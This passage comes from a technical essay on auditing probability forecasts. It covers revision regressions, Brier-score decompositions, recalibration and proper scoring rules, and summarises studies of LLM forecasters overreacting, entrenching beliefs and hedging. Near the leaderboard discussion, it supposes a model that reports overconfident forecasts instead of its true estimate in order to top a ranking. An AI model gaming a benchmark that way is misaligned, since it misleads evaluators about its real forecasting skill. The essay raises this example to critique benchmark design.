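If the total is 20, the four forecasts average 15.5, which is 1.5 higher than before and still 4.5 too low. This happens for every total: the average error is exactly three times the average revision, so b is 3. Each forecaster rightly gives no weight to dice they cannot see, and therefore each die affects only one forecast in four. Averaging does not restore that weight. (Averages of several models' probabilities can be too cautious for the same reason.)

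A positive b for the average forecast may therefore mean only that information is spread among many people. An auditor has to run the regression on individual forecasts to tell whether the forecasters themselves are biased.

The sign of b can differ between average and individual forecasts. Broer and Kohlhas (2024), in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, studied US inflation forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has polled economists every quarter since 1968. For forecasts one year ahead, b was clearly positive for the average but clearly negative for individuals. Differences in forecasters' information can explain the positive sign but not the negative one, because forecasters always know their own revisions.

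### Movement and uncertainty

A rational forecaster should change its opinion only as much as it learns. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test for probabilities. They measure *movement* as the sum of squared changes in the probability p, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty over any period.

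The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to q, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since q equals p on average whatever the value of p, the right-hand side averages zero.

The jump from the last forecast to the outcome also counts as movement, and it removes all the remaining uncertainty. When the hedger forecasts 0.6, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so the expected movement is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20.

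| Forecaster | Expected movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Hedger | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Extreme | 0.20 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The hedger's forecasts imply more uncertainty than its errors justify, while the extreme forecaster's imply none, even though it is wrong a fifth of the time. The constant forecaster passes. No step that starts at exactly 0.5 can fail, because 2p − 1 is then zero. The test detects forecasts that tend to move back toward 0.5 (too much movement) or further away from it (too little).

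With only one forecast per question, the test adds little to the efficiency slope. If the forecasts are right on average, the gap between movement and reduction is just twice the difference between the variance of the forecasts and their covariance with the outcomes. The test is more useful for a long series of updates. A question that starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25 by the time it resolves, however often the forecaster updates. An AI that swings between 40% and 60% every day reaches that total within a week.

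Augenblick and Rabin show that large movement on a single question can be enough to reject rationality, since a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.1. Very little movement on one question is not enough to reject it, because a favorite may move gradually toward a win over many weeks with little news.

They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. On Betfair, a betting market, movement and reduction were close to equal once they removed very rapid price changes, which probably reflected trading noise.

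Noise adds twice its variance to the movement at each revision. Typical answers in Fezzi's cancer trials varied by about 2 percentage points between identical runs. An AI with that much noise, updating every day for 100 days, would add about 0.08 to its movement, a third of the total allowed for a question starting at 50%. Augenblick and Rabin argue that very large random errors should be detected as a fault rather than removed as a nuisance. For an AI, it helps to know whether the fault is noise or overreaction, because averaging its answers will remove only the noise.

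### Facts the forecaster already had

The constant forecaster has now passed tests of calibration and movement, and its slope is undefined. To catch it, the auditor needs a fact that the forecaster knew, and can then check whether that fact predicts the errors:

outcome − forecast = a + b × revision + c × known fact + residual

For forecasts without revisions, the auditor can drop the revision term or replace it with the forecast itself. Suppose the constant forecaster's prompt included a market price of either 0.8 or 0.2. The forecaster's errors average +0.3 when the price is 0.8 and −0.3 when it is 0.2, which gives c = 1 and means the forecaster ignored the price completely.

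The method also detects a forecaster whose noise and shrinkage cancel to give a slope of 1. If the price was available, regressing the errors on both the forecast and the price gives coefficients of −1 on the forecast and +1 on the price. The predicted error is then the price minus the forecast, so adding it to the forecast gives the price.

This is relevant to Prophet Arena because *LLM-as-a-Prophet* included market data in the prompts, so missing information cannot explain the models' caution. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, gave cautious forecasts even when the market price was close to certainty. That caution could still be justified if the prices were too extreme. Regressing the forecast errors on the forecasts and prices across all markets, not only those that resolved to Yes, would show whether the models should have moved closer to the price.

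A predictable revision does not always mean the forecaster was irrational. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compared Kalshi prices with the National Blend of Models, an automated US government forecast that updates every hour. When the market expected a higher temperature than the official forecast, the next official revision tended to be upward. In Chicago, when the official forecast changed by 1°F, the market moved by only about 0.02°F around the announcement, so traders seem to have known most of the news already. The official forecast could be better, but the problem is its inputs, which leave out publicly available market prices.

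With human forecasters, motives matter as well. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, added the publicly known surprise in the previous round's average forecast to the regression for the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Individuals gave that average too little weight and their other information too much. The regression can show that forecasters misused a fact, but not why. Gemmi and Valchev suggest that forecasters want to stand out from their competitors, so their published numbers may differ from what they believe. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay secret for five years, showed neither weighting pattern. Broer and Kohlhas, who found overreaction to some public facts and underreaction to others, attribute this to overconfidence instead.

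### Language models that extrapolate

Researchers often give forecasters an artificial series of numbers, because the right forecast is then known. A common choice is

next value = constant + ρ × latest value + random shock

where ρ is the *persistence*. If ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 10 above average, the best forecast is 4 above average. A forecaster who acts as if ρ were 0.8 will say 8. Its forecasts vary twice as much as they should, which gives an efficiency slope of 0.5, and the latest value predicts its errors.

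Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed LLMs 40 values of such a series and asked for the next two, then revealed one more value and asked again. They calculated the persistence implied by each model's answers. It was too high for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, as it is for people, and close to the true value for larger models from the same three families.

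Some overstatement of persistence would be reasonable. A rational forecaster cannot determine ρ exactly from forty values, so will guess somewhere in the middle, which is too high when the truth is 0 and too low when it is 1. Comparing assumed with true persistence therefore has the same problem as grouping forecasts by outcome. Overreaction even when ρ is 1 would be better evidence of a fault.

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B a forecasting task at six levels of persistence and ran the Coibion-Gorodnichenko regression. The coefficient b rose steadily from −0.456 at ρ = 0 to −0.260 at ρ = 1. The value at ρ = 0 is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because past values are then useless and every revision is a mistake, even for a rational forecaster who is still learning this. At ρ = 1, however, uncertainty about persistence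 should make b positive. Noise in the forecasts could make it negative instead, but the noise would need a standard deviation nearly three quarters that of the revisions the new data justified. Repeated runs could show whether the noise is that large.

They then trained the model on about 30,000 examples in which the answer was the rational forecast. On new series, b was between −0.073 and −0.027 and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Since the training answers contained no noise, the training may have removed noise as well as overreaction.

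Stock returns are a harder test, because nobody knows the right forecast. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rank the stocks from 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. The model saw 12 weeks of returns without company names or dates. It favored recent winners, but in these data recent winners tended to do worse afterward, so on average the stocks it ranked higher had lower returns. The model also extrapolated in simulated series where a high return made a low one more likely to follow.

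Chen and colleagues tried asking the model for step-by-step reasoning and warning it about biases. The most effective prompt had GPT-4o consider research on investors' extrapolation and write itself a new prompt, which reduced the problem by about 30%.

Gao and colleagues got better results by training Qwen3-32B on actual returns from 2001 to 2011. Before training, the model raised its forecast for a stock by 0.39 percentage points for every extra point of return in the latest month. After training, when tested on 2016 to 2024, it lowered its forecast by 0.12 points instead. This direction matches the tendency of returns to reverse, but the size may be wrong. If actual returns reversed by less than 0.12 points, the trained model would be overreacting in the opposite direction. Regressing its errors on the latest return would show whether it is.

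### Beliefs that change during reasoning

LLMs now often write out their reasoning before answering, and their opinions may shift along the way. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those shifts were predictable. A separate LLM read the reasoning and estimated the probability the model seemed to hold at each step. The Martingale Score is the slope from regressing changes in this probability on its earlier value. A positive score means models tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

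The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about academic papers. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and topic had positive scores, which means that probabilities already above the average tended to rise further. The mean score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. With a score of 0.037, a probability 20 points above the average probability would rise by about 0.7 points per step.

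But a positive score may also mean that the starting probability was too cautious. If a model begins as the hedger, with 0.6 and 0.4, and reasons its way to 0.8 and 0.2, its score is +2 and its forecasts have become optimal. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires checking the forecasts against outcomes. He and colleagues found that setups with scores further from zero had larger squared errors, which favors entrenchment. But some of those setups included an instruction to stick to the first opinion, and comparing different setups doesn't show how reasoning changed the accuracy of any one forecast.

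In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemical and biological experiments in batches, saw the results, and chose again. Another LLM estimated from their reasoning which ingredients or settings they thought best.

Such estimates contain errors, and Akke and colleagues realized that these errors would make even a rational agent seem to overreact, with a negative Martingale Score and too much movement. They corrected the score by using the belief from one step earlier, whose measurement error is independent of the later ones:

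corrected score = Cov(change, previous belief) / Cov(current belief, previous belief)

The usual formula gave −0.035 for a simulated rational agent, while the corrected one gave 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. After similar corrections to both tests, all five LLMs still overreacted, most strongly to the first batch of results. The same measurement problem makes the earlier positive scores more convincing, because independent errors in reading the beliefs would have lowered them.

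Both findings can be right, because the models in the Martingale Score experiments were mostly reasoning about information they already had, while the models that chose experiments received new data at every step.

A third comparison found that models reacted too little to news, but missing information may explain the result. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, matched 1,613 news items to questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked small open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters for a forecast before and after reading the item. The models often moved in the same direction as the site's users but by much less. The users could read everything published between the two dates, while each model received only one short news item, so a smaller revision could be the right response.

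### Can regularization explain the signs?

Economists usually attribute over- and underreaction to psychology. In *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, Frank, Gao and Yang (2025) ran the Coibion-Gorodnichenko regression on company earnings forecasts from ordinary machine-learning programs, which have no psychology, and also found violations. The coefficient b was near zero for forecasts one year ahead but strongly negative for forecasts two years ahead. Yet between 1986 and 2019 the programs' mean squared error was 7% lower than human analysts'.

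Their explanation is *regularization*, the practice of pulling a model's estimated coefficients toward zero. This adds some bias but stops the model from fitting chance patterns in limited data, so it often makes forecasts more accurate. In their theory, a forecaster wants to predict a company's true earning power, which has persistence ρ and variance S, but sees only a signal with added noise of variance V. The forecast is a multiple of the latest signal, and a penalty λ makes that multiple smaller. If the noise is independent over time, then

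b = [(1 − ρ²)λ − ρ²V] / [(1 − ρ²)S + (1 + ρ²)V]

The penalty raises b, toward apparent underreaction, and the noise lowers it. When Frank and colleagues varied the penalty in their programs, b changed as the formula predicts. It was also more negative for young companies and those that spend heavily on research, whose earnings are harder to interpret.

The forecaster in this theory uses only the latest signal, so the formula does not show that the best possible forecasts fail the test. With ρ = 0.8, S = V = 1 and no penalty, the formula gives b = −0.32, and the expected squared error in predicting earning power is 0.68. Using all the earlier signals as well would reduce this error to 0.60 and make b zero. The test therefore correctly rejects the forecaster who uses only the latest signal and ignores other useful information.

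A regularization penalty doesn't help in this example either, because the forecaster already knows ρ and the variances. It is useful when forecasters have to estimate such numbers from limited data. Even if they do as well as anyone could at the time, an auditor with decades of later data may find a pattern in their errors. To judge them fairly, the auditor should estimate a correction from earlier forecasts and check whether it improves later ones. Seong and Lee's regression corrections failed to improve the Bank of Korea's forecasts, so it is unclear that the bank could have avoided its errors.

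Frank and colleagues also found that human analysts with degrees in subjects such as statistics and computer science showed almost no bias before 2013 but overreacted strongly afterward. Other analysts changed much less. Free machine-learning software became widely available around 2013, so this pattern fits the idea that the trained analysts had adopted machine learning, although the researchers inferred the analysts' methods from their degrees.

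Regularization cannot explain the clearest LLM results. The simulated series had no measurement noise, so V is zero and the formula reduces to b = λ/S, which is never negative, but Qwen3-32B's coefficients were negative at every level of persistence. Stock returns tended to reverse, which implies a negative weight on last month's return. A penalty could shrink that weight to zero, but it could not make it positive and so produce a forecast that winners will keep winning.

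## Splitting a forecast score into calibration and information

Developers usually compare forecasting models by their average score over many questions. One model can beat another because it has better information or because it states its information more accurately, and the average doesn't show which. Statisticians can separate the two if the score rewards honest forecasts.

### Scores that reward honesty

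The mean squared error of probability forecasts is known as the *Brier score*. It is proper, so honest forecasts get the best expected score. Suppose someone believes that an event has a chance of p and reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is the penalty for departing from the conditional mean, which here is p. Any report other than p has a worse expected score, so the Brier score is *strictly proper*.

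Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose forecasters earn points equal to the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect 0.68 points for forecasting 80%, but 0.80 points for forecasting 100%.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* how badly such a score can mislead. They used 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve centered on the average of five runs of a weather model, and they varied the curve's width. The typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread of the five runs, so the curves needed to be wider than the runs implied. Four proper scores were best at widths between 1.62 and 2.41 times the spread. The improper score, which is the height of the curve at the outcome, was best at 0.05 times the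 spread, so tuning a model on it would have produced nearly certain forecasts.

### Murphy's three parts

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, we group the N cases by forecast. In group k, n is the number of cases, F is the forecast, and y is the share of cases in which the event happened. The base rate across all N cases is ȳ.

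- calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × (Fₖ − yₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (yₖ − ȳ)²
- uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the terms can be computed from three scores. The auditor scores the original forecasts, recalibrated forecasts that replace each value with the share of events that happened in its group, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Calibration error is how much recalibration improves the original score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast. Uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

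The last row of this table shows the forecaster whose noise and shrinkage cancel, from the discussion of slopes. This forecaster gives probabilities of 0.8 or 0.5 for likely events and 0.5 or 0.2 for unlikely ones.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Hedger | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Extreme | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
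| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Noisy and shrunk | 0 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.205 |

The hedger and the extreme forecaster have the same values in every column. Neither the total score nor the calibration error can show whether forecasts are too cautious or too bold, because squaring the gaps removes their direction. An auditor can find the direction by comparing the spread of the forecasts before and after recalibration. Recalibration raises the hedger's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers the extreme forecaster's from 0.5 to 0.3.

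The constant forecaster has no calibration error but the worst score. Paleka and colleagues warn that judging models by calibration can penalize useful forecasting. In this example, it would penalize the hedger by ranking it below the constant forecaster.

Recalibration can remove calibration error but cannot add information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, measure the information that a forecaster had but did not pass on. In their example, half of the events have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but loses 0.16 because it ignores this difference. By the same calculation, the constant forecaster in the running example loses 0.09 and the noisy one loses 0.045. The hedger loses nothing, because its two forecasts still separate the two kinds of event.

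Low resolution is therefore a fault only if better information was available. To estimate the loss, an auditor needs a good approximation of the true probabilities given everything the forecaster could see. A stronger reference model might provide one, but the estimate then depends on how good that model is.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) applies Murphy's terms to five ways of organizing AI agents into forecasting systems. Every system used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and prompt template, had no web search, and forecast 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted how each way of organizing the agents would affect calibration and resolution, and three of their five predictions were right. But after correction for multiple comparisons, no two systems differed significantly,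 so 100 questions were too few to show which was better.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

*Sharpness* is how concentrated a forecast is. A probability near 0 or 1 is sharp, and so is a narrow range for tomorrow's temperature. An auditor can measure sharpness without knowing any outcomes, so sharpness alone is not evidence of skill. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration.

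For yes/no events, we can measure sharpness by the average of F(1 − F), which is the expected Brier score if the forecaster's probabilities were right. Lower values mean sharper forecasts.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Hedger | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Extreme | 0 | 0.20 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Among calibrated forecasters the two scores are equal, so the sharpest forecaster is also the most accurate. The optimal forecaster correctly ranks above the constant one. The extreme forecaster is the sharpest of the four, but it isn't calibrated, so its sharpness doesn't count in its favor.

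### Recalibration with the CORP method

Murphy's formulas work well when a forecaster uses only a few values. If nearly every forecast is different, auditors usually sort them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. They then draw a *reliability diagram*, which plots how often events happened in each bin against the bin's average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal, forecasts that are too cautious form a line steeper than the diagonal, and overconfident ones form a flatter line.

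The choice of bins can change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different diagrams. Their alternative, CORP, determines the bins from the data. Its only assumption is that events with higher forecasts are at least as likely to happen. It uses *isotonic regression* to find the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the forecast rises.

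Take eight questions, sorted by forecast:

| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

1. Start with the outcomes and look for a value followed by a lower one. The 1 at a forecast of 0.2 comes before a 0 at 0.3, so replace both with their average, 0.5.
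2. The next outcome, at 0.4, is 0, which is lower than 0.5. Average all three outcomes to get 0.33.
3. Continue along the row. The outcomes at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are 1, 1 and 0, and they average 0.67.
4. Stop when the values never fall from left to right.
5. Plot the recalibrated values against the original forecasts. Each flat stretch is a bin.
6. Score the original forecasts, the recalibrated ones and the base rate. Here the Brier scores are 0.225, 0.167 and 0.25.

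Recalibration improves the score by 0.058, which is CORP's measure of miscalibration. The recalibrated forecasts beat the base rate by 0.083, which is its measure of discrimination. These correspond to Murphy's calibration error and resolution, and equal them if the event frequencies never fall as the forecast rises, but can differ otherwise. For example, Yates's market analyst, whose stocks always rose when he gave them a low chance of rising, has high resolution by Murphy's formula, but CORP would average all his cases together and find no discrimination.

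Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the method to 24-hour rain forecasts for Niamey from July to September 2016:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Weather model with statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
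| Statistical model without weather simulation | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European Centre's model scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, yet it discriminated better than two of the methods that beat it. Its main problem was miscalibration. When the model gave a 17% to 38% chance of rain, it rained 12.5% of the time. An auditor who saw only the total scores might have discarded useful information.

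*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) shows that the method also works for numerical forecasts and grades, where it averages the outcomes in the same way.

### Calibration error in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will almost always show some calibration error on a finite set of questions. Suppose the optimal forecaster answers 100 questions, 50 of each kind. By chance, perhaps 43 of the likely events happen instead of the expected 40. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, averages the absolute gaps between forecast and frequency, so a gap in one bin cannot cancel a gap in another. The optimal forecaster's measured error will average about 0.045 over repeated samples of this size, although its true calibration error is zero.

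The size of this bias depends on the forecasts. If the events had chances of 98% and 2%, a calibrated forecaster would average only about 0.015. Less informed forecasters can therefore look worse calibrated than better informed ones even when both are perfectly calibrated. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns that the overestimate can differ between models and proposes subtracting an estimate of it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that tests using the uncorrected figure reject well-calibrated models too often.

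Prophet Arena's calibration errors of 0.041 to 0.067 come from 1,367 events. Even with that many events, split evenly into ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average a calibration error close to 0.03 by chance.

Bins that are too wide have the opposite effect. If an auditor put all of the hedger's forecasts in one bin, the average forecast would be 0.5 and half of the events would have happened, so the calibration error would be zero.

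A similar problem affects recalibration. Auditors who test a correction on the same questions they learned it from will always find that it helps, or at least does no harm. In the example with eight questions, CORP changed 0.1 to 0 and 0.9 to 1 based on one question each, and nobody should use those forecasts. Reusing the same questions is acceptable for a diagnosis, but *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) points out that a recalibration model meant for making predictions needs testing on independent data.

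The running example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an auditor has 20 questions, ten of each kind, and replaces each forecast by the frequency in its group:

| Forecaster | Average gain on the same questions | Average gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.016 | −0.016 |
| Hedger | 0.056 | 0.024 |

Recalibration makes the optimal forecaster worse, even though it appears to help. The hedger does benefit, but by less than half as much as it appears to. With 2,000 questions, both distortions would shrink to 0.00016.

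An auditor should therefore learn the correction on one set of questions and measure the gain on another. Related questions, such as those that depend on the same election, should stay in the same set. Otherwise, the correction could partly reflect an outcome that also decides the test questions. If the aim is only to measure calibration error, the auditor can learn from the first set whether forecasts at each level are too high or too low, then measure how far outcomes in the second set differ from the forecasts in the expected direction, on average. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that an estimate based on absolute gaps is unbiased if the direction of the correction is right for every miscalibrated forecast, however wrong its size.

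### What other measures reward

Changing the score can change which forecast is best, or how much each fault costs.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 80% |
| Hedger | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 80% |
| Extreme | 0.20 | Infinite | 0.20 | 80% |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 50% |

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper and ranks the optimal forecaster first, but it gives an infinite penalty to a wrong forecast made with certainty. The hedger and the extreme forecaster therefore tie under squared error but not under the logarithmic score.

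The extreme forecaster has the lowest absolute error because forecasting the median outcome minimizes the expected error, and the median is 1 for an event with an 80% chance. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which side of 0.5 each forecast falls, so it gives the first three forecasters the same score.

Businesses often score numerical forecasts by absolute percentage error, according to surveys summarized in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011). If a shop is equally likely to sell 50, 100 or 150 loaves, a forecast of 50 has the lowest expected percentage error, although average sales are 100. An auditor who compared such forecasts with average sales would find a large bias, but the choice of score would have caused it.

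Rankings can reward gambling even when the underlying score is proper. Paleka and colleagues give the example of answering questions in 2023 about US politics in 2025, with the presidential election still a toss-up. A forecaster who picks a winner and makes every other forecast fit that guess is much more likely to top the benchmark than a calibrated one.

Suppose ten equally informed models answer questions that all depend on such an election. Nine of them forecast 0.5 on every question and score 0.25. The tenth gives 0.9 to every outcome that would follow from one candidate's victory and 0.1 to the rest. Its expected score is 0.41, much worse than the others', but half the time it scores 0.01 and ranks first alone. If it had reported its true estimate of 0.5, it would have tied with the others. The top model on a leaderboard may therefore have made overconfident forecasts and been lucky,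 especially if many models compete and the questions share a few causes. Repeating the contest on unrelated events would reveal that its expected score is worse.

### Intervals and point forecasts

Forecasts of a quantity often come with a range. A *quantile* is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, so a 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval.

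The *quantile loss* rewards forecasters for reporting the quantiles they believe by penalizing the two kinds of miss at different rates. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. A forecaster who sets the quantile too low will incur the larger penalty too often. Averaging this loss over all quantiles and doubling it gives the CRPS, which, as described earlier, adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

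A good interval needs more than correct coverage. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a series whose uncertainty changes over time, using three methods to construct 95% intervals. The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance of any miss.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given current conditions | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
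| Same interval every time | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest average width | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method achieved its narrow average by shrinking the interval to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest.

Intervals that are too narrow are a different fault from point forecasts that vary too little. In an example from Gneiting and colleagues, the outcome is a number M, which a forecaster can know, plus unpredictable noise. Both parts average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, so the outcome has a standard deviation of 1.41. Their ideal forecaster centers a bell curve on M, and another always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes. We can add a third, who centers the curve on half of M and widens it to match the resulting errors, and a fourth, who centers it on M but makes it half as wide as it should be.

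| Forecaster | Standard deviation of point forecasts | Efficiency slope | Coverage of 90% interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.56 |
| Long-run distribution | 0 | undefined | 90% | 0.80 |
| Halves M | 0.5 | 2 | 90% | 0.63 |
| Curve too narrow | 1 | 1 | 59% | 0.61 |

The forecaster who halves M over-shrinks the point forecasts but would pass an audit that checked only coverage, because the intervals have exactly the right coverage. An audit that checked only the slope would miss the last forecaster's badly overconfident intervals, since the point forecasts are efficient.

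Grouping cases by forecast reveals miscalibration that the overall coverage doesn't show. When the forecaster who halves M predicts 1, M is 2, and the 90% interval contains only about 80% of outcomes. Nearly all the misses fall above the interval.

### More capable models and runaway growth

A model can do well on yes/no questions and badly on the distributions behind them. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found this in *Is Capability a Liability?*, a study of forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing. They asked up to 30 LLMs for five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and scored the answers with the CRPS. They calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores and their ratings on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. A positive correlation means more capable models forecast better.

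| Test | Shortest horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game from ForecastBench-Sim | +0.67 | −0.42 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | +0.64 | −0.41 |

On yes/no questions about the same game worlds, the correlation was +0.45. The kind of question did not cause the reversal. For the four game quantities that often decline, such as treasury and territory, Merrill and colleagues converted the models' quantiles into probabilities of exceeding the median outcome. For the same forecasts, the correlation was +0.50 with the Brier score and −0.51 with the CRPS.

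This can happen even though the CRPS is only the Brier score added up over thresholds, because small penalties at many thresholds can add up to a large one. Suppose an outbreak ends with 500 cases, and a model gave a 10% chance of exceeding every threshold from 1,000 to 100,000. The Brier penalty is just 0.01 at each of these thresholds, but the whole range adds 990 to the CRPS. In the measles data at 16 weeks, more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes, so the CRPS penalty must come mainly from more extreme thresholds. Merrill and colleagues recommend the CRPS or a range of high thresholds for future benchmarks, but their results suggest that those thresholds would have to go beyond the 90th percentile.

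To find the cause, they simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced transmission. The models saw 60 days of unlabeled, rising numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. When growth was linear and then dropped, more capable models did better (+0.61). The problem seems to arise when accelerating growth reverses, because stronger models recognize the exponential trend and extend it further.

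Within the Llama 3.1 family, too, both greater size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that training raised the median CRPS by only 19%, but it made the score at least ten times worse in 41% of the epidemics.

Some of these tests include only growth that later stopped. This is a form of grouping by outcome, and it penalizes even a rational forecaster who assigns the right probability to continued growth. All the simulated epidemics slowed down, and Merrill and colleagues chose real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because the trends had reversed. The measles and game results are stronger evidence because the researchers did not select those cases for a reversal. The measles set included all 1,339 combinations of state and season with adequate data. Missing information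 cannot explain why stronger models did worse there, since every model received the same numbers.

Context helped with the measles forecasts. Among 23 models, the correlation at 20 weeks weakened from −0.50 to −0.08 when the models were told that the series showed a communicable disease. Telling them that a series showed hyperinflation made no difference, even though they could usually identify the crisis when asked.

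The more capable models gave wider intervals than other models, and more of the outcomes fell below their 90% quantiles. Averaged across models, though, only 61% of outcomes in the game and 21% in the measles data fell below the 90% quantile, so these quantiles were usually too low. The poor average scores therefore seem to come from a minority of enormous overshoots. An auditor who widened every interval to fix the coverage could make those overshoots worse.

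## Do language models hedge their probabilities too much?

Some developers believe that LLMs hedge, for example by giving a 60% chance to an event that deserves 85%. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) write that the LLMs behind the forecasting system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater "hedge too much and are too cautious". They think the likely cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They did not test this explanation, which would require forecasts from the same model before and after that training.

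The evidence that LLMs hedge in general is mixed. A correction that makes forecasts more extreme improved the AIA Forecaster's score, but it worsened the score of a newer system in a 2026 study with the same lead author. Other researchers have found LLMs overconfident.

### Two chosen examples

Alur and colleagues include two samples of reasoning by o3, an OpenAI model, to show what hedging looks like. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the following month, and it did. But o3 had also estimated that the index rises in about 61% of months, and a forecaster who knows little else should say about 60%.

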